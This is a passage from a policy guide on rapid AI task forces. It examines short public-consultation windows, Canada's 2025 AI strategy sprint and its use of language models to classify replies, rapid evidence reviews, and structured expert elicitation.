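
Most of the people AI affects will be outside a group of ten or twenty, however carefully the convener chooses its members. A consultation lets them tell the group about harms its members have never seen. The self-employed translator who could not afford 40 unpaid days might still spend an evening answering questions, provided she hears about the consultation in time and somebody reads her answers.

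### How long governments usually allow

The British government's 2008 code of practice told departments to allow at least twelve weeks for consultation in most cases. In July 2012 the Cabinet Office replaced the code with principles that let each department choose a proportionate period, typically between two and twelve weeks. This made compliance harder to check, because whether four weeks is "proportionate" is a matter of opinion.

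The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, still requires at least 12 weeks of public consultation on proposals that need an impact assessment, a study of their likely economic, social and environmental effects. But the Commission can skip the assessment in cases of "political urgency", and public consultation then becomes optional. The Commission is revising these rules, and AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reports that the plan would let it shorten the 12-week minimum by up to six weeks.

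A 120-day task force that consulted for 12 weeks would have 36 days left for everything else. It has to consult for less time and find ways to lose as little as possible by doing so.

### The European Ombudsman on urgent proposals

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates complaints about EU institutions. Civil society organisations complained to her about three sets of proposals that the European Commission had prepared in a hurry, without impact assessments. One loosened environmental rules for farmers, another weakened companies' duties to check their supply chains for abuses, and the third dealt with migrant smuggling. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) sets out her findings.

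The farming proposal followed protests in several countries, some of them violent. The Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations. It said it wanted to hear from those "directly concerned" and already knew roughly what environmental organisations thought. It presented the proposal on 15 March 2024, and the law passed on 13 May. The Commission published its summary of the evidence seven months after that, too late for anyone to use it in the debate over the law.

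Anjinho found that the Commission had not explained why it couldn't have consulted other groups in the same time. The deadline may explain why the Commission made only four calls, but not why all four went to farmers, since calling an environmental organisation takes no longer. Similarly, for the supply-chain proposal, the Commission held a two-day event for selected guests, most of whom represented industry, and could not explain how it had chosen them.

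The Commission also gave its own departments less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening, to comment on the supply-chain proposal. Its rules normally allow them ten working days, or 48 hours in urgent cases. This internal deadline was separate from the time the public had to reply.

The Commission argued in its defence that its rules on preparing laws are flexible and expressly allow exceptions, and that it had collected enough evidence by other means. It added that the European Parliament and the member states had confirmed the urgency by passing the farming proposal almost unchanged within two months. Their speed shows that lawmakers wanted the change quickly, but not that they knew how it would affect the environment.

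Anjinho accepted that the Commission must sometimes act fast. But she objected that it had never defined urgency, so its leaders could call anything urgent, and that it had kept no proper record of who had waived the usual steps or why. In the supply-chain case, the record was an email that gave no reason. She concluded that these failings together amounted to maladministration.

The European Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions, and argued in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) that more focused impact assessments would let it prepare them for more of its proposals. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases in June but left several doubts unresolved. The Ombudsman found "political context", one of the Commission's listed grounds for urgency, too vague.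 The Commission also planned to rely mainly on calls for evidence, which invite comments before officials have worked out their preferred options, and she wanted people to be able to comment on those options too.

### Does a short window change who replies?

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour those with time and resources, and are especially hard on civil society organisations, small businesses and people with heavy workloads at home or in their jobs. This is plausible because an association whose board meets once a month has one chance to approve a reply in a 31-day window and two or three in 12 weeks, while a company with a policy department can reply in days.

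But nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect, and comparing past consultations does not help much. When the Commission asked for views on revising its own rules, 122 of the 288 replies came from companies and business associations, and 29 from EU citizens. In Canada's 31-day consultation on AI, 83% of respondents answered as individuals. The two also differed in subject, publicity and the form of the questions, and any of these could matter more than the number of days. A government could measure the effect by giving a random half of its routine consultations six weeks and the rest twelve, then comparing who replied.

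### Canada's 31-day sprint

In September 2025, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a "national sprint" to renew the country's AI strategy. He promised the new strategy by the end of the year, nearly two years earlier than planned, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM. The sprint combined a task force of experts with a public consultation that ran from 1 to 31 October.

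The task force grew from 26 members to 28. *Carney's haste may make bad AI policy* (Patriquin, 2025) reported that each member had 30 days to write a memo of five to seven pages, drawing on their own knowledge and that of their networks. They did not have to agree on a joint report. Ian Rae, a member who runs a cloud computing company, said of the timeline, "I'm not happy about it." Another member feared that the government had already made its plan and that the task force was only for show.

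The public survey had the same eight themes as the task force. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the summary that the innovation ministry later published, lists the members and the questions:

| Theme | Members | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | 4 |
| Adoption across industry and government | 3 | 3 |
| Commercialisation | 3 | 3 |
| Scaling companies and attracting investment | 4 | 4 |
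| Safe AI and public trust | 4 | 3 |
| Education and skills | 4 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 3 | 3 |

Scassa pointed out in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy* that only three members worked on safety and trust at the launch. Solomon added a fourth, a law student, after Black academics protested that the task force had no Black members. One of the four was the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models. Safety then had as many members as any other theme, but the group leaned towards growth because adoption, commercialisation and scaling were separate themes with ten members between them.

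Scassa also complained that the task force had no experts on employment or the environment, although one member was a researcher at a public-sector union. She thought the instruction for members to consult their networks sounded like "insider networking", which would leave few records that the public could request. A spokesperson for Solomon replied that the members were diverse and came from different sectors and across the country.

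None of the survey's 26 questions covered job losses or environmental damage. Several invited respondents to help with a goal the government had already chosen, such as getting "more and stronger AI industrial champions". The deadline does not explain this, since questions about job losses would have taken no longer to write.

More than 11,300 people and organisations replied, a record for the ministry. They gave about 64,600 answers, so the average respondent answered fewer than six of the 26 questions. About half described themselves as interested Canadians, 19% as business representatives and 13% as academics or researchers.

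It is hard to tell who was missing, partly because ISED published no breakdown by income, ethnicity or Indigenous identity. Among the 3,132 respondents who gave their organisation's location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35% worked in information technology or cybersecurity.

In October, more than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter against the sprint, according to *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, a statement from ICLMG, a coalition that monitors civil liberties. The signatories wanted a longer consultation period, a more equitable task force and a rewritten survey. The group behind the letter announced a boycott, while other critics took part under protest. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, welcomed a new strategy in its *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission*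 but told the government that the sprint was not a serious or inclusive consultation.

Several signatories then organised their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI, which opened on 21 January 2026. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) describes three ways to take part: a basic submission, a more advanced one for experts, and small local gatherings. The organisers provided guides to help community groups write a submission together, and initially set a deadline of 15 March, 53 days after the launch.

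The organizers of the People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions and sent them to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that several submissions raised job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory equity and human rights assessments of AI in the public sector. Another group, which had held its own small consultation, suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI.

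The People's Consultation was open at least three weeks longer than the official one but drew far fewer replies. This is weak evidence about the effect of time, because a volunteer project cannot match a government's publicity, and one submission could represent a whole meeting. But it shows that extra time alone is not enough to bring in large numbers of people. The boycott also had a disadvantage for its supporters, because the dataset that the government analysed did not include the views of anyone who stayed away. The prime minister's launch announcement mentions the 11,000 official submissions and the task force, but not the People's Consultation.

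### What the haste gained

The government published the strategy on 4 June 2026, 216 days after the consultation closed. A 12-week window would have closed on 23 December, still 163 days before publication. Cutting the window to 31 days therefore saved at most 53 days, and the government had more than enough time to allow the full 12 weeks.

The decision looked more reasonable in September 2025, when Solomon meant to publish by the end of the year and a 12-week window would have left him about a week to read the replies and finish the text. His mistake came later, when he postponed the strategy to 2026 but neither reopened the consultation nor asked for comments on a draft.

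The government had a good case for hurrying the strategy itself. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes Canada as one of the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale, and warns that this could drive talent and start-ups abroad and leave critical parts of the industry under foreign control. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told the Canadian Press that he liked the urgency because the technology was moving fast and Canada was not keeping up. Many of the task force's members also considered delay harmful. Even with the postponement, the strategy came out more than a year ahead of the original plan.

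These are arguments for starting sooner and drafting faster, but none of them shows that the public had to reply in 31 days. The strategy also left much of the work for later. CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) described it as "light on timelines and details".

### How language models sorted the answers

In December 2025, Solomon said that ISED was translating and summarising the replies with an AI platform that was built inside the government and complied with federal rules, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy* (2025). The summary came out in February 2026, about three months after the window closed. ISED said this was months faster than traditional methods.

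The ministry, ISED, used a commercial survey tool to pick out keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built what it called a classification pipeline from four large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One model came from Cohere and the others from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The pipeline cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and staff checked the work at several stages. ISED then drafted its summary from the pipeline's output and copied some of the wording directly.

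ISED said that the system had "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents". This figure covers only the sorting of responses, and does not measure whether the summary was fair, whether the categories were right, or whether a sentence in the summary reflected 50 answers or 5,000. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an analysis by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, notes that the ministry did not explain how it determined success.

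If each of the 64,600 answers counted once, an error rate of 10% would put 6,460 of them in the wrong category. Random errors would do limited harm to the overall picture. For example, if 1% of the answers, or 646, made the same unusual argument, the system would misplace about 65 of them and leave about 581 for someone to find.

Errors may not be random, because a model may find unusual arguments harder to recognise than common ones. A system that is right 99% of the time could still misplace all 646 of those answers, and one that is right 90% of the time could misplace every answer from ten minorities of that size. The published figure therefore does not rule out the loss of the views that a consultation is supposed to add to what officials already know. There is no evidence that this happened in Canada, and outside researchers advised ISED on how to search for "meaningful minority opinions".

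In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, listed other things the ministry had not explained, including the prompts, the criteria for each category and how staff had checked the results. Attard-Frost added that respondents could not opt out of having AI process their answers. It was also unclear whether any of their data had left the country, even though the strategy promises digital sovereignty.

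ISED gave almost no numbers for how many respondents held each view, so BetaKit counted keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Productivity came up in 21% and environmental harms in 27%, although no question asked about environmental harms.

These percentages are rough. A keyword count does not show whether someone who writes "privacy" wants a new law or thinks the existing one is too strict. Respondents also tend to repeat the words of the question, so one question about keeping research "ethically grounded" and another about the "business enabling environment" could have inflated the counts for ethics and the environment. Still, the similar totals for benefits and harms suggest that respondents cared about harm much more than the choice of themes implied.

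### Did the summary hide disagreement?

Scassa's colleague Michael Geist, in *An Illusion of Consensus*, accused the government of softening what its experts had told it. He gave all 32 task force reports to two chatbots, ChatGPT and Perplexity, and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. He compared the results with the official summary and found that the experts were much blunter about slow government and the shortage of capital in Canada. They also disagreed about regulation. Some wanted binding rules soon, while others feared that broad rules would slow adoption and disadvantage Canadian companies. The official summary presented trust and safety as a goal everyone shared.

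Geist's test has the same weakness as the method he was criticising, since nobody can tell from a chatbot's summary what the chatbot missed. He also asked for disagreements, which practically guaranteed he would get some. The ChatGPT output, published as Michael Geist's *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions*, reports "a striking level of consensus on diagnosis" and treats most disputes as secondary. It describes even the dispute about regulation as one over timing.

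People who read the reports themselves give better support for his conclusion. A reporter read all 348 pages for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*. One member, Daniel Debow, wanted "clear and lightweight" rules and told the government not to revive its failed AI bill. Mary Wells wanted an independent regulator and a ban on uses whose risks are too severe, and Doyin Adeyemi also wanted some uses to be off limits. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser at the ministry who read every report, made a similar point in BetaKit's *An insider's take on Canada's AI task force report*: "The diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not."

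Geist was right about regulation but overstated some other points. He wrote that the official summary did not engage with government procurement, but ISED reported calls for the government to become an "anchor customer" and to fix "risk-averse purchasing behaviours". The summary did leave out the more uncomfortable argument that grants protect weak companies from competition. ISED also wrote that people were divided between optimism and scepticism, though only in its account of the public survey.

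Scassa suspected that ISED had similarly softened the public's views. Respondents had called for strict regulation and penalties, but in its conclusion ISED wrote of "regulatory clarity" and a "general consensus" in favour of audits, certification and literacy programmes. She called this a convenient consensus, close to what the government was probably going to do anyway. The conclusion did include one of the tougher demands, for strict liability laws, in a sentence about security.

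Outsiders cannot tell whether AI or an official softened the text, and civil servants also wrote bland summaries before chatbots existed. ISED had three months to correct a smooth draft, though a deadline makes it tempting to accept one.

The ministry deserves credit for publishing the survey answers and all 32 reports, which made this criticism possible, although Geist implied that the survey answers were unavailable. Scassa pointed out that critics could start work without waiting for access-to-information requests, and wanted other departments to publish their material too. ISED removed respondents' names, but Attard-Frost found that the data still contained job descriptions and personal stories that might identify them.

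### What respondents asked for and what they got

The table compares some of the requests in ISED's summary with the prime minister's announcement of the strategy. An announcement does not cover everything in a strategy, so a request missing from it may still be in the strategy.

| What respondents asked for | Launch announcement |
|---|---|
| A national AI literacy strategy | Entry-level training for all Canadians |
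| Computing power under Canadian control | A public supercomputer and investment in domestic computing |
| Government purchases from Canadian AI companies | Included |
| Protection of privacy | New laws on personal information, including protection against deepfakes |
| Independent audits and risk-based certification | More public evaluations of models by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but no duty on companies to undergo audits |
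| Strict liability laws | No mention |
| Consent and fair pay for creators whose work AI uses | No mention |
| Protection against job losses | Retraining, and up to 90,000 jobs and placements for young people |
| Less environmental harm | Clean energy and environmental standards for new computing facilities |

The strategy most closely follows the requests that fit the government's original themes. Respondents who wanted companies to bear new costs, through liability or payments to creators, got much less of what they asked for. Many also urged caution about adopting AI, but the strategy aims to raise adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034.

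This pattern fits Scassa's suspicion that the government already knew what it wanted. But the government could also have weighed the requests and rejected some of them, as it is entitled to do. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell which happened. The short window probably does not explain the gaps, because respondents argued for liability and creators' rights within the 31 days, and ISED recorded their arguments.

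### Standards for a short window

Conveners can make up for some of the lost time before the consultation opens, without using the task force's 120 days. If they announce the dates a month ahead and circulate draft questions, an association can put the subject on its board's agenda, and outsiders can point out what the questions omit. A few calls to unions and environmental groups would probably have exposed the gaps in Canada's survey.

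About halfway through the window, around day 20 of the 120-day schedule, staff should compare the replies so far with a list of the groups that would bear the harm, and call those that are missing. A half-hour interview, with notes that the person can correct afterwards, is much less work for a small charity than a written submission. Paying 20 such groups $1,500 each would cost $30,000. The task force should offer a flat fee before it knows what the groups will say, and publish the list of recipients, to avoid suspicion that it is buying support.

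A second round of comments, on the draft, would meet Anjinho's objection that people should be able to comment on worked-out options. It need not add any days, because the schedule already allows two weeks for outside review and the group can publish the draft when it goes to reviewers. Two weeks is too short for many organisations, so the group should announce the dates on day 5 and ask only what is wrong or missing. Those who replied in the first round can also see whether the group understood them. The extra comments will make the revision harder, because staff must deal with them as well as the reviewers' reports.

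With a few hundred replies, staff should read them all. Even Canada's 64,600 answers would take about 1,080 hours to read at one minute each, or a little under three weeks for ten full-time readers. Sorting and summarising them would take longer. AI is still useful for translating answers, grouping similar ones and checking for points that tired readers missed.

If a group does rely on AI to sort the replies, an audit could work as follows:

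1. Staff publish the names of the models, the prompts and the list of categories.
2. Two people classify a random sample of answers without seeing the AI's choices. With 400 answers and a 90% success rate, the margin of error is about three percentage points.
3. They also check at least 50 answers from each category, or all of them if there are fewer. A view that 1% of respondents hold would appear only about four times in the random sample, too few to show whether the AI recognises it.
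4. Someone reads every answer that the AI could not place, because new arguments are most likely to end up there.
5. The summary gives a number for each claim about what respondents think, and reports the success rate for each category as well as overall.

The summary needs a separate section for arguments that few people made but that point to a risk missing from the group's list, because an argument's popularity should not determine whether the group hears about it. One nurse who describes how a hospital's software fails may matter more than a thousand people who say they are worried. A person should write this section and quote the original answers.

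The group should then remove identifying details from the answers, publish them, and give each respondent a reference number. Respondents could use it to look up how the AI had classified their answer and report mistakes within a week. Those who check won't be typical, so their reports cannot replace the random sample, but the auditors may learn of a kind of error they did not think to look for.

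## Reviewing evidence and collecting expert estimates in weeks

Consultation replies can alert a task force to a harm, but they rarely show how common it is. For that, the group needs published research or, where little exists, expert estimates. Reviewing research and collecting estimates both normally take far longer than a rapid group has. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) cites an average of 67 weeks between registering a full review and publishing it, whereas the 120-day schedule gives staff 30 days.

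### What a rapid review leaves out

In a systematic review, reviewers try to find and assess all the research on a question, using a method they set out in advance. They search several databases, screen the titles and abstracts of everything they find, and read the full text of whatever looks relevant. They then extract each study's results, judge how much its design could have biased them, and combine the results across studies. Two people usually screen every record independently, so each can catch what the other misses.

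A rapid review shortens or omits some of these steps to save time. A review that completes every step in full is still a systematic review, even if a large team finishes it in four months.

The best-known rules come from Cochrane, an international network that reviews research on health care. Garritty, Hamel and colleagues (2024), in *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews*, set out its current guidance, which has 24 recommendations and a time limit of six months. These are the main savings:

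| Step | Usual full review | Cochrane's rapid version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | As many outcomes as the subject needs | At most seven outcomes, including harms |
| Search | Several databases and unpublished reports | At least two databases, with a check of the search terms |
| Screening | Two people read every record | Two people read about 20%, and one continues alone if they agree well |
| Extraction | Two people work independently | One person extracts, and a second verifies the critical figures |
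| Appraisal of quality | Two people judge each study | One person judges, and a second verifies |

Reviewers use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to decide whether two screeners "agree well". It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of records they agree on and *c* is the share they would agree on by chance. Cochrane suggests a threshold of 0.8. Two people who each accept 10% of the records would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is 0.13 / 0.18, or 0.72, which is below the threshold, so both have to keep reading.

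Garritty and colleagues label only five of the 24 recommendations as based wholly or partly on evidence. The rest are expert opinion, and the 20% figure comes from the group's own experience. An evaluation of 128 rapid reviews found that many teams had skipped steps in an earlier version of the guidance, such as checking the search terms, often because they lacked time.

In *Rapid Reviews*, a tutorial for reviewers, Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer-Streit (2026) recommend rapid reviews only for narrow questions, and only if the people who commission the review accept the shortcuts and the bias they may cause. "What will AI do to jobs?" is too broad, but staff could finish a review of whether companies that adopted AI have hired fewer junior programmers.

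### How often shortcuts change the answer

In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) took a random sample of 60 Cochrane reviews and repeated each search in 14 shorter ways. Whenever a shorter search missed studies, they recalculated the result and asked the original reviewers whether their conclusion would change. Searching only one database, Embase, would have changed 27% of conclusions, compared with 8% for searching three databases and the reference lists of the studies found there.

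Those figures include conclusions that the reviewers would still have reached, but with less certainty. Searching two databases, or one plus reference lists, led to the opposite conclusion in only about 2% of cases, although with a sample of 60 reviews the true rate could be as high as 9%.

Marshall and colleagues simulated shortcuts on a much larger scale, in 2,512 Cochrane reviews. Using only PubMed, a free medical index, changed the estimated effect by at least 20%, or left no usable data, in about 10% of reviews. In an earlier survey, the median risk of a wrong answer that guideline developers and policymakers would accept was also about 10%. The real risk of using only PubMed is probably higher, because the simulation assumed that a searcher would find every relevant study in the index. Ignoring research more than five years old was far worse, leaving 48% of the reviews with no studies.

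Fewer studies compare whole reviews. Marshall and colleagues mention 16 pairs of rapid and full reviews on the same topics, and in two pairs the conclusions differed in important ways. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* tested nine rapid reviews on three topics. Seven of them, all six on cancer and one of the three on a public health topic, reached the same conclusion as the full review. The other two no longer contained enough information to support any conclusion.

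Nine reviews are too few for a firm rule, but the public health failures should concern AI task forces, whose questions are probably more like those in public health than those about cancer drugs. If a short search missed existing evidence, a task force would wrongly enter "too little evidence" in its omitted-risk log. The log should therefore record where staff looked and for how long.

Having one person screen alone saves about 60% of the screening time. But in a randomised trial cited in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies, while pairs missed 3%. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports that single screeners in earlier research missed a median of 5%, with a range from 0 to 58%. It also mentions a study in which single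 screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases.

### Why AI evidence is different

These results come from medicine, where reviewers can search large registers of clinical trials that measure similar outcomes. Cochrane's guidance covers only whether health treatments work. AI has no comparable register, and much of the evidence about the newest models appears in preprints (papers released before peer review) and company reports. For instance, only Anthropic could supply the evidence from its search of its own test records.

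Cochrane advises rapid reviewers to limit their search for material published outside journals, but accepts that for some topics this material matters more than what is in the databases. AI is probably one of those topics, so staff should start with preprints and the websites of companies, safety institutes and independent testers. They should not cut the quality appraisal, because a company's report may have had no outside check. For each important source, staff should note who paid for it, whether outsiders could repeat the test and, if they can tell, which results it leaves out.

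Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests by the researchers Haman and Školník. In 2023, they asked ChatGPT to find papers for a literature review. Two thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, and they firmly recommended against using it for research. Two years later, they repeated the test with ChatGPT's newer Deep Research tool and strongly recommended it.

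A recently published paper can describe tests of older models. The British study *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025, but its researchers did the work in early 2024 with ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2. Staff should record which model each study tested, and when. Limiting the search to the past five years would exclude almost nothing useful about the abilities of current models, but it would exclude useful research on jobs during earlier waves of automation.

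Egan and colleagues also showed how much a quick review of a policy question depends on who does it. Two junior researchers with the same instructions reviewed how new technology affects British growth and productivity, one with AI tools and one without. Each listed about 20 references, but only four appeared on both lists. Even so, four of the six mechanisms each identified were similar, as were two of their three conclusions. The AI tools explain some of the difference, but Egan and colleagues also attributed it to personal judgment and the short search. A task force could have two people search separately for the first three days and then compare their lists.

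### Asking experts: Delphi and IDEA

Research may give no answer, especially about a harm that has not happened yet. In that case, structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' separate estimates, is better than asking the experts in a meeting.

In the Delphi method, a facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and they answer privately and give reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers in one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous name to sway the others. The IDEA protocol is a variant that adds open discussion but does not aim for consensus. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, describe its four stages:

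1. **Investigate.** Experts study the same file of evidence and answer alone. For each quantity they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence, from 50 to 100%, that the truth lies within their range.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone's answers without names and asks why they differ. This often reveals that people understood the question differently.
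3. **Estimate.** Experts answer again, alone.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second answers by calculation.

The protocol calls for 10 to 20 experts. They need to know the subject, but Jiang and colleagues cite research in which publications and years of experience were poor predictors of accuracy. A convener can therefore choose some less prominent people with little loss of accuracy.

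Preparation takes between two weeks and four months, and the elicitation takes two to six weeks. A 120-day group can keep both near the short end of these ranges if it asks only a few questions. Staff could start writing the questions on day 20 and send them out with the evidence on day 44. The discussion on day 51 would open the group's debate, and final answers would be due on day 57.

Evidence that the results are accurate is encouraging but thin. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information improved Delphi-style forecasts, and early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, IDEA has also helped experts predict which research findings other scientists could replicate. That article comes from people who helped develop IDEA and so have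 an interest in its success. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) blames the slow uptake of such methods on a shortage of examples showing that they work under tight limits on time and money.

Jiang and colleagues recommend IDEA for trials in rare diseases, but admit they cannot tell whether it is more accurate there than other methods, because the data to check the estimates seldom exist. Estimates of rare AI harms have the same problem. A task force can at least add a few questions whose answers will be known before it reports, such as the next leading model's score on a public test, and publish how accurate its experts' estimates were.

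### When one expert says 30%

Suppose a task force asks five experts for the yearly chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack closes several hospitals for at least a day. After the first round, the answers are:

| Expert | Lowest | Best | Highest | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | Attackers prefer richer targets |
| B | 1% | 2% | 5% | The record of past attacks, adjusted for AI |
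| C | 0.5% | 2% | 6% | The same record, with more doubt about its relevance |
| D | 1% | 3% | 10% | AI finds flaws faster than hospitals fix them |
| E | 15% | 30% | 50% | Most hospitals rely on one supplier's outdated software |

The mean of the best estimates is 7.6% and the median is 2%, and the choice between them could decide the policy. For example, if such an attack would cost $10 billion and a $500 million programme would prevent it for a year, the programme is worth buying when the chance of an attack is above 5%. It would therefore be worth buying based on the mean but not the median.

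Neither number describes what the experts think. The simplest method in IDEA averages the experts' lowest, best and highest values separately, which gives a range of 3.6 to 14.8% that contains no expert's best estimate. Jiang and colleagues also describe pooling, in which the analyst turns each expert's answer into a curve of likely values and adds the curves with equal weight. The pooled curve would have one peak near 2% and a smaller one near 30%, so a reader could see the disagreement.

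Averages can also mislead when officials extend them over time. If the chance is the same every year, an average of 7.6% a year becomes 55% over ten years. If staff instead calculate each expert's ten-year chance and then average the five, they get 34%, which is lower because E's ten-year chance cannot exceed 100%. The median annual estimate gives 18% over ten years.

A facilitator should therefore spend the discussion finding out why E differs. E may have misread the question and counted attacks that close a single hospital, in which case the second answer will fall. E may know something about the supplier that the others do not, and staff can check it with the health ministry. If all five accept the same facts and E still says 30%, the disagreement is real and belongs in the report. The group could write:

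Five experts put the yearly chance at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 30%. Two of the four lower estimates rest on the record of past attacks, one on attackers' preference for richer targets, and one on AI finding flaws faster than hospitals fix them. The highest rests on the hospitals' dependence on one supplier. The other four experts expect that supplier to update its software in time. An audit of the software would help settle the question.

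This takes about a minute to read and gives the minister a cheap next step that would not have been apparent from the mean or the median.

### What AI assistants can speed up

AI may remove the need to have a single person screen the research, which is one of the riskier shortcuts. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a system that identified 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human researchers with graduate training, and was about equally good at rejecting irrelevant ones. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the humans. The system also reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, and people checked every discrepancy. In three of the 12, the new results changed whether an effect was statistically significant.

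Cochrane's rapid review specialists advised reviewers not to automate any step fully (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*). They cited earlier studies in which AI tools made wrong screening decisions in a median of 10% of cases and extraction errors in 14%. But they encouraged reviewers to use AI as a second reader, and noted that people can make errors in up to half of the data they extract.

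*Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, an October 2026 survey of research, also favours using AI as a second screener, because AI's performance varied more between topics than between models. Many of the studies behind this advice tested models that are well out of date, so current models may make fewer errors than those studies reported. Staff should test their chosen tool on a sample of their own records to find its error rate on their topic.

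Time savings in practice have been smaller than the two-day figure suggests. In the test by Egan and colleagues, the review with AI took 90.5 hours and the one without it took 117.75, a saving of 23%. AI cut the time for analysing papers by more than half, but the resulting draft was weaker and needed 27 hours of revision instead of 18. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial with five reviewers, AI saved an estimated 7.9 minutes per article, but the trial was too small to rule out no saving. Challener and O'Horo (2026) wrote in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* that the tool's reported 100% accuracy concerned mostly bibliographic details, since it had not extracted any numerical results.

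Avis and colleagues tested three AI tools in 19 short research projects for the British Foreign Office, in tests that ended in April 2025. Most projects allowed six days of work. Researchers found the tools most useful for exploring a topic and clarifying the question, and less useful for judging sources or writing. Their comments on speed were 44% positive and 6% negative, while their comments on quality were 22% positive and 28% negative.

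Newer "deep research" systems search the web by themselves and write a report with citations. They suit a group with little time, but the citations need checking. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's system and 94% for Claude with web search. At those rates, 18 to 66 claims in a report with 300 citations would lack proper support. Checking all 300 at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, which one person could finish within the 15 days the schedule allows for reading replies and checking evidence.

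A claim can be false even if its citation is real. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research systems documents that argued for false conclusions, and the systems sometimes adopted those conclusions. Extra checks before and after the research made this less common but did not stop it. Companies and campaigners publish a great deal about AI policy, so staff need to trace each important claim to its original source and check whether independent evidence supports it.

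| Task | Use of AI | Check by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding research | Suggest search terms and sources | Run a separate search without AI and compare the lists |
| Screening | Read every record as a second screener | Decide whenever AI and the first screener disagree |
| Extracting results | Copy figures into a table | Compare every figure that supports a finding with the original |
| Appraising quality | Flag missing details on funding or methods | Make the judgment |
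| Summarising | Summarise one document at a time | Open each cited source and find the passage |

The advice to summarise one document at a time follows from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traced citation mistakes through systems of several AI agents. Most agents made many mistakes, but those that summarised a single document did not.

The group should disclose its use of AI here, including the version of each model, just as it does for consultation replies. Gartlehner and colleagues recommend the same disclosure for Cochrane reviews. Staff also have to read a tool's terms before uploading anything. Avis and colleagues warn that some providers claim broad rights to reuse uploads, which would rule out using those tools on confidential evidence from a company or a whistleblower.

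## Running the group's discussions under a deadline

The 120-day schedule gives the members 15 days to debate the evidence and the estimates. Conveners appoint several experts because each knows something the others don't, but the group loses that advantage if members don't share what they know during the debate. Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the best answer only if members share facts that no one else in the group has.

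*Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) used a typical hidden-profile task, in which groups of three students chose which of two cholesterol drugs a company should sell. Drug B was better overall, with 12 advantages and 9 drawbacks, while drug A had 9 advantages and 12 drawbacks. But Bowman split the facts favouring B among the three students, so each student's sheet listed seven advantages and four drawbacks for A, and four advantages and seven drawbacks for B. Before they talked, 87% of the students preferred A. Of the volunteers who read the complete list, 82% preferred B.

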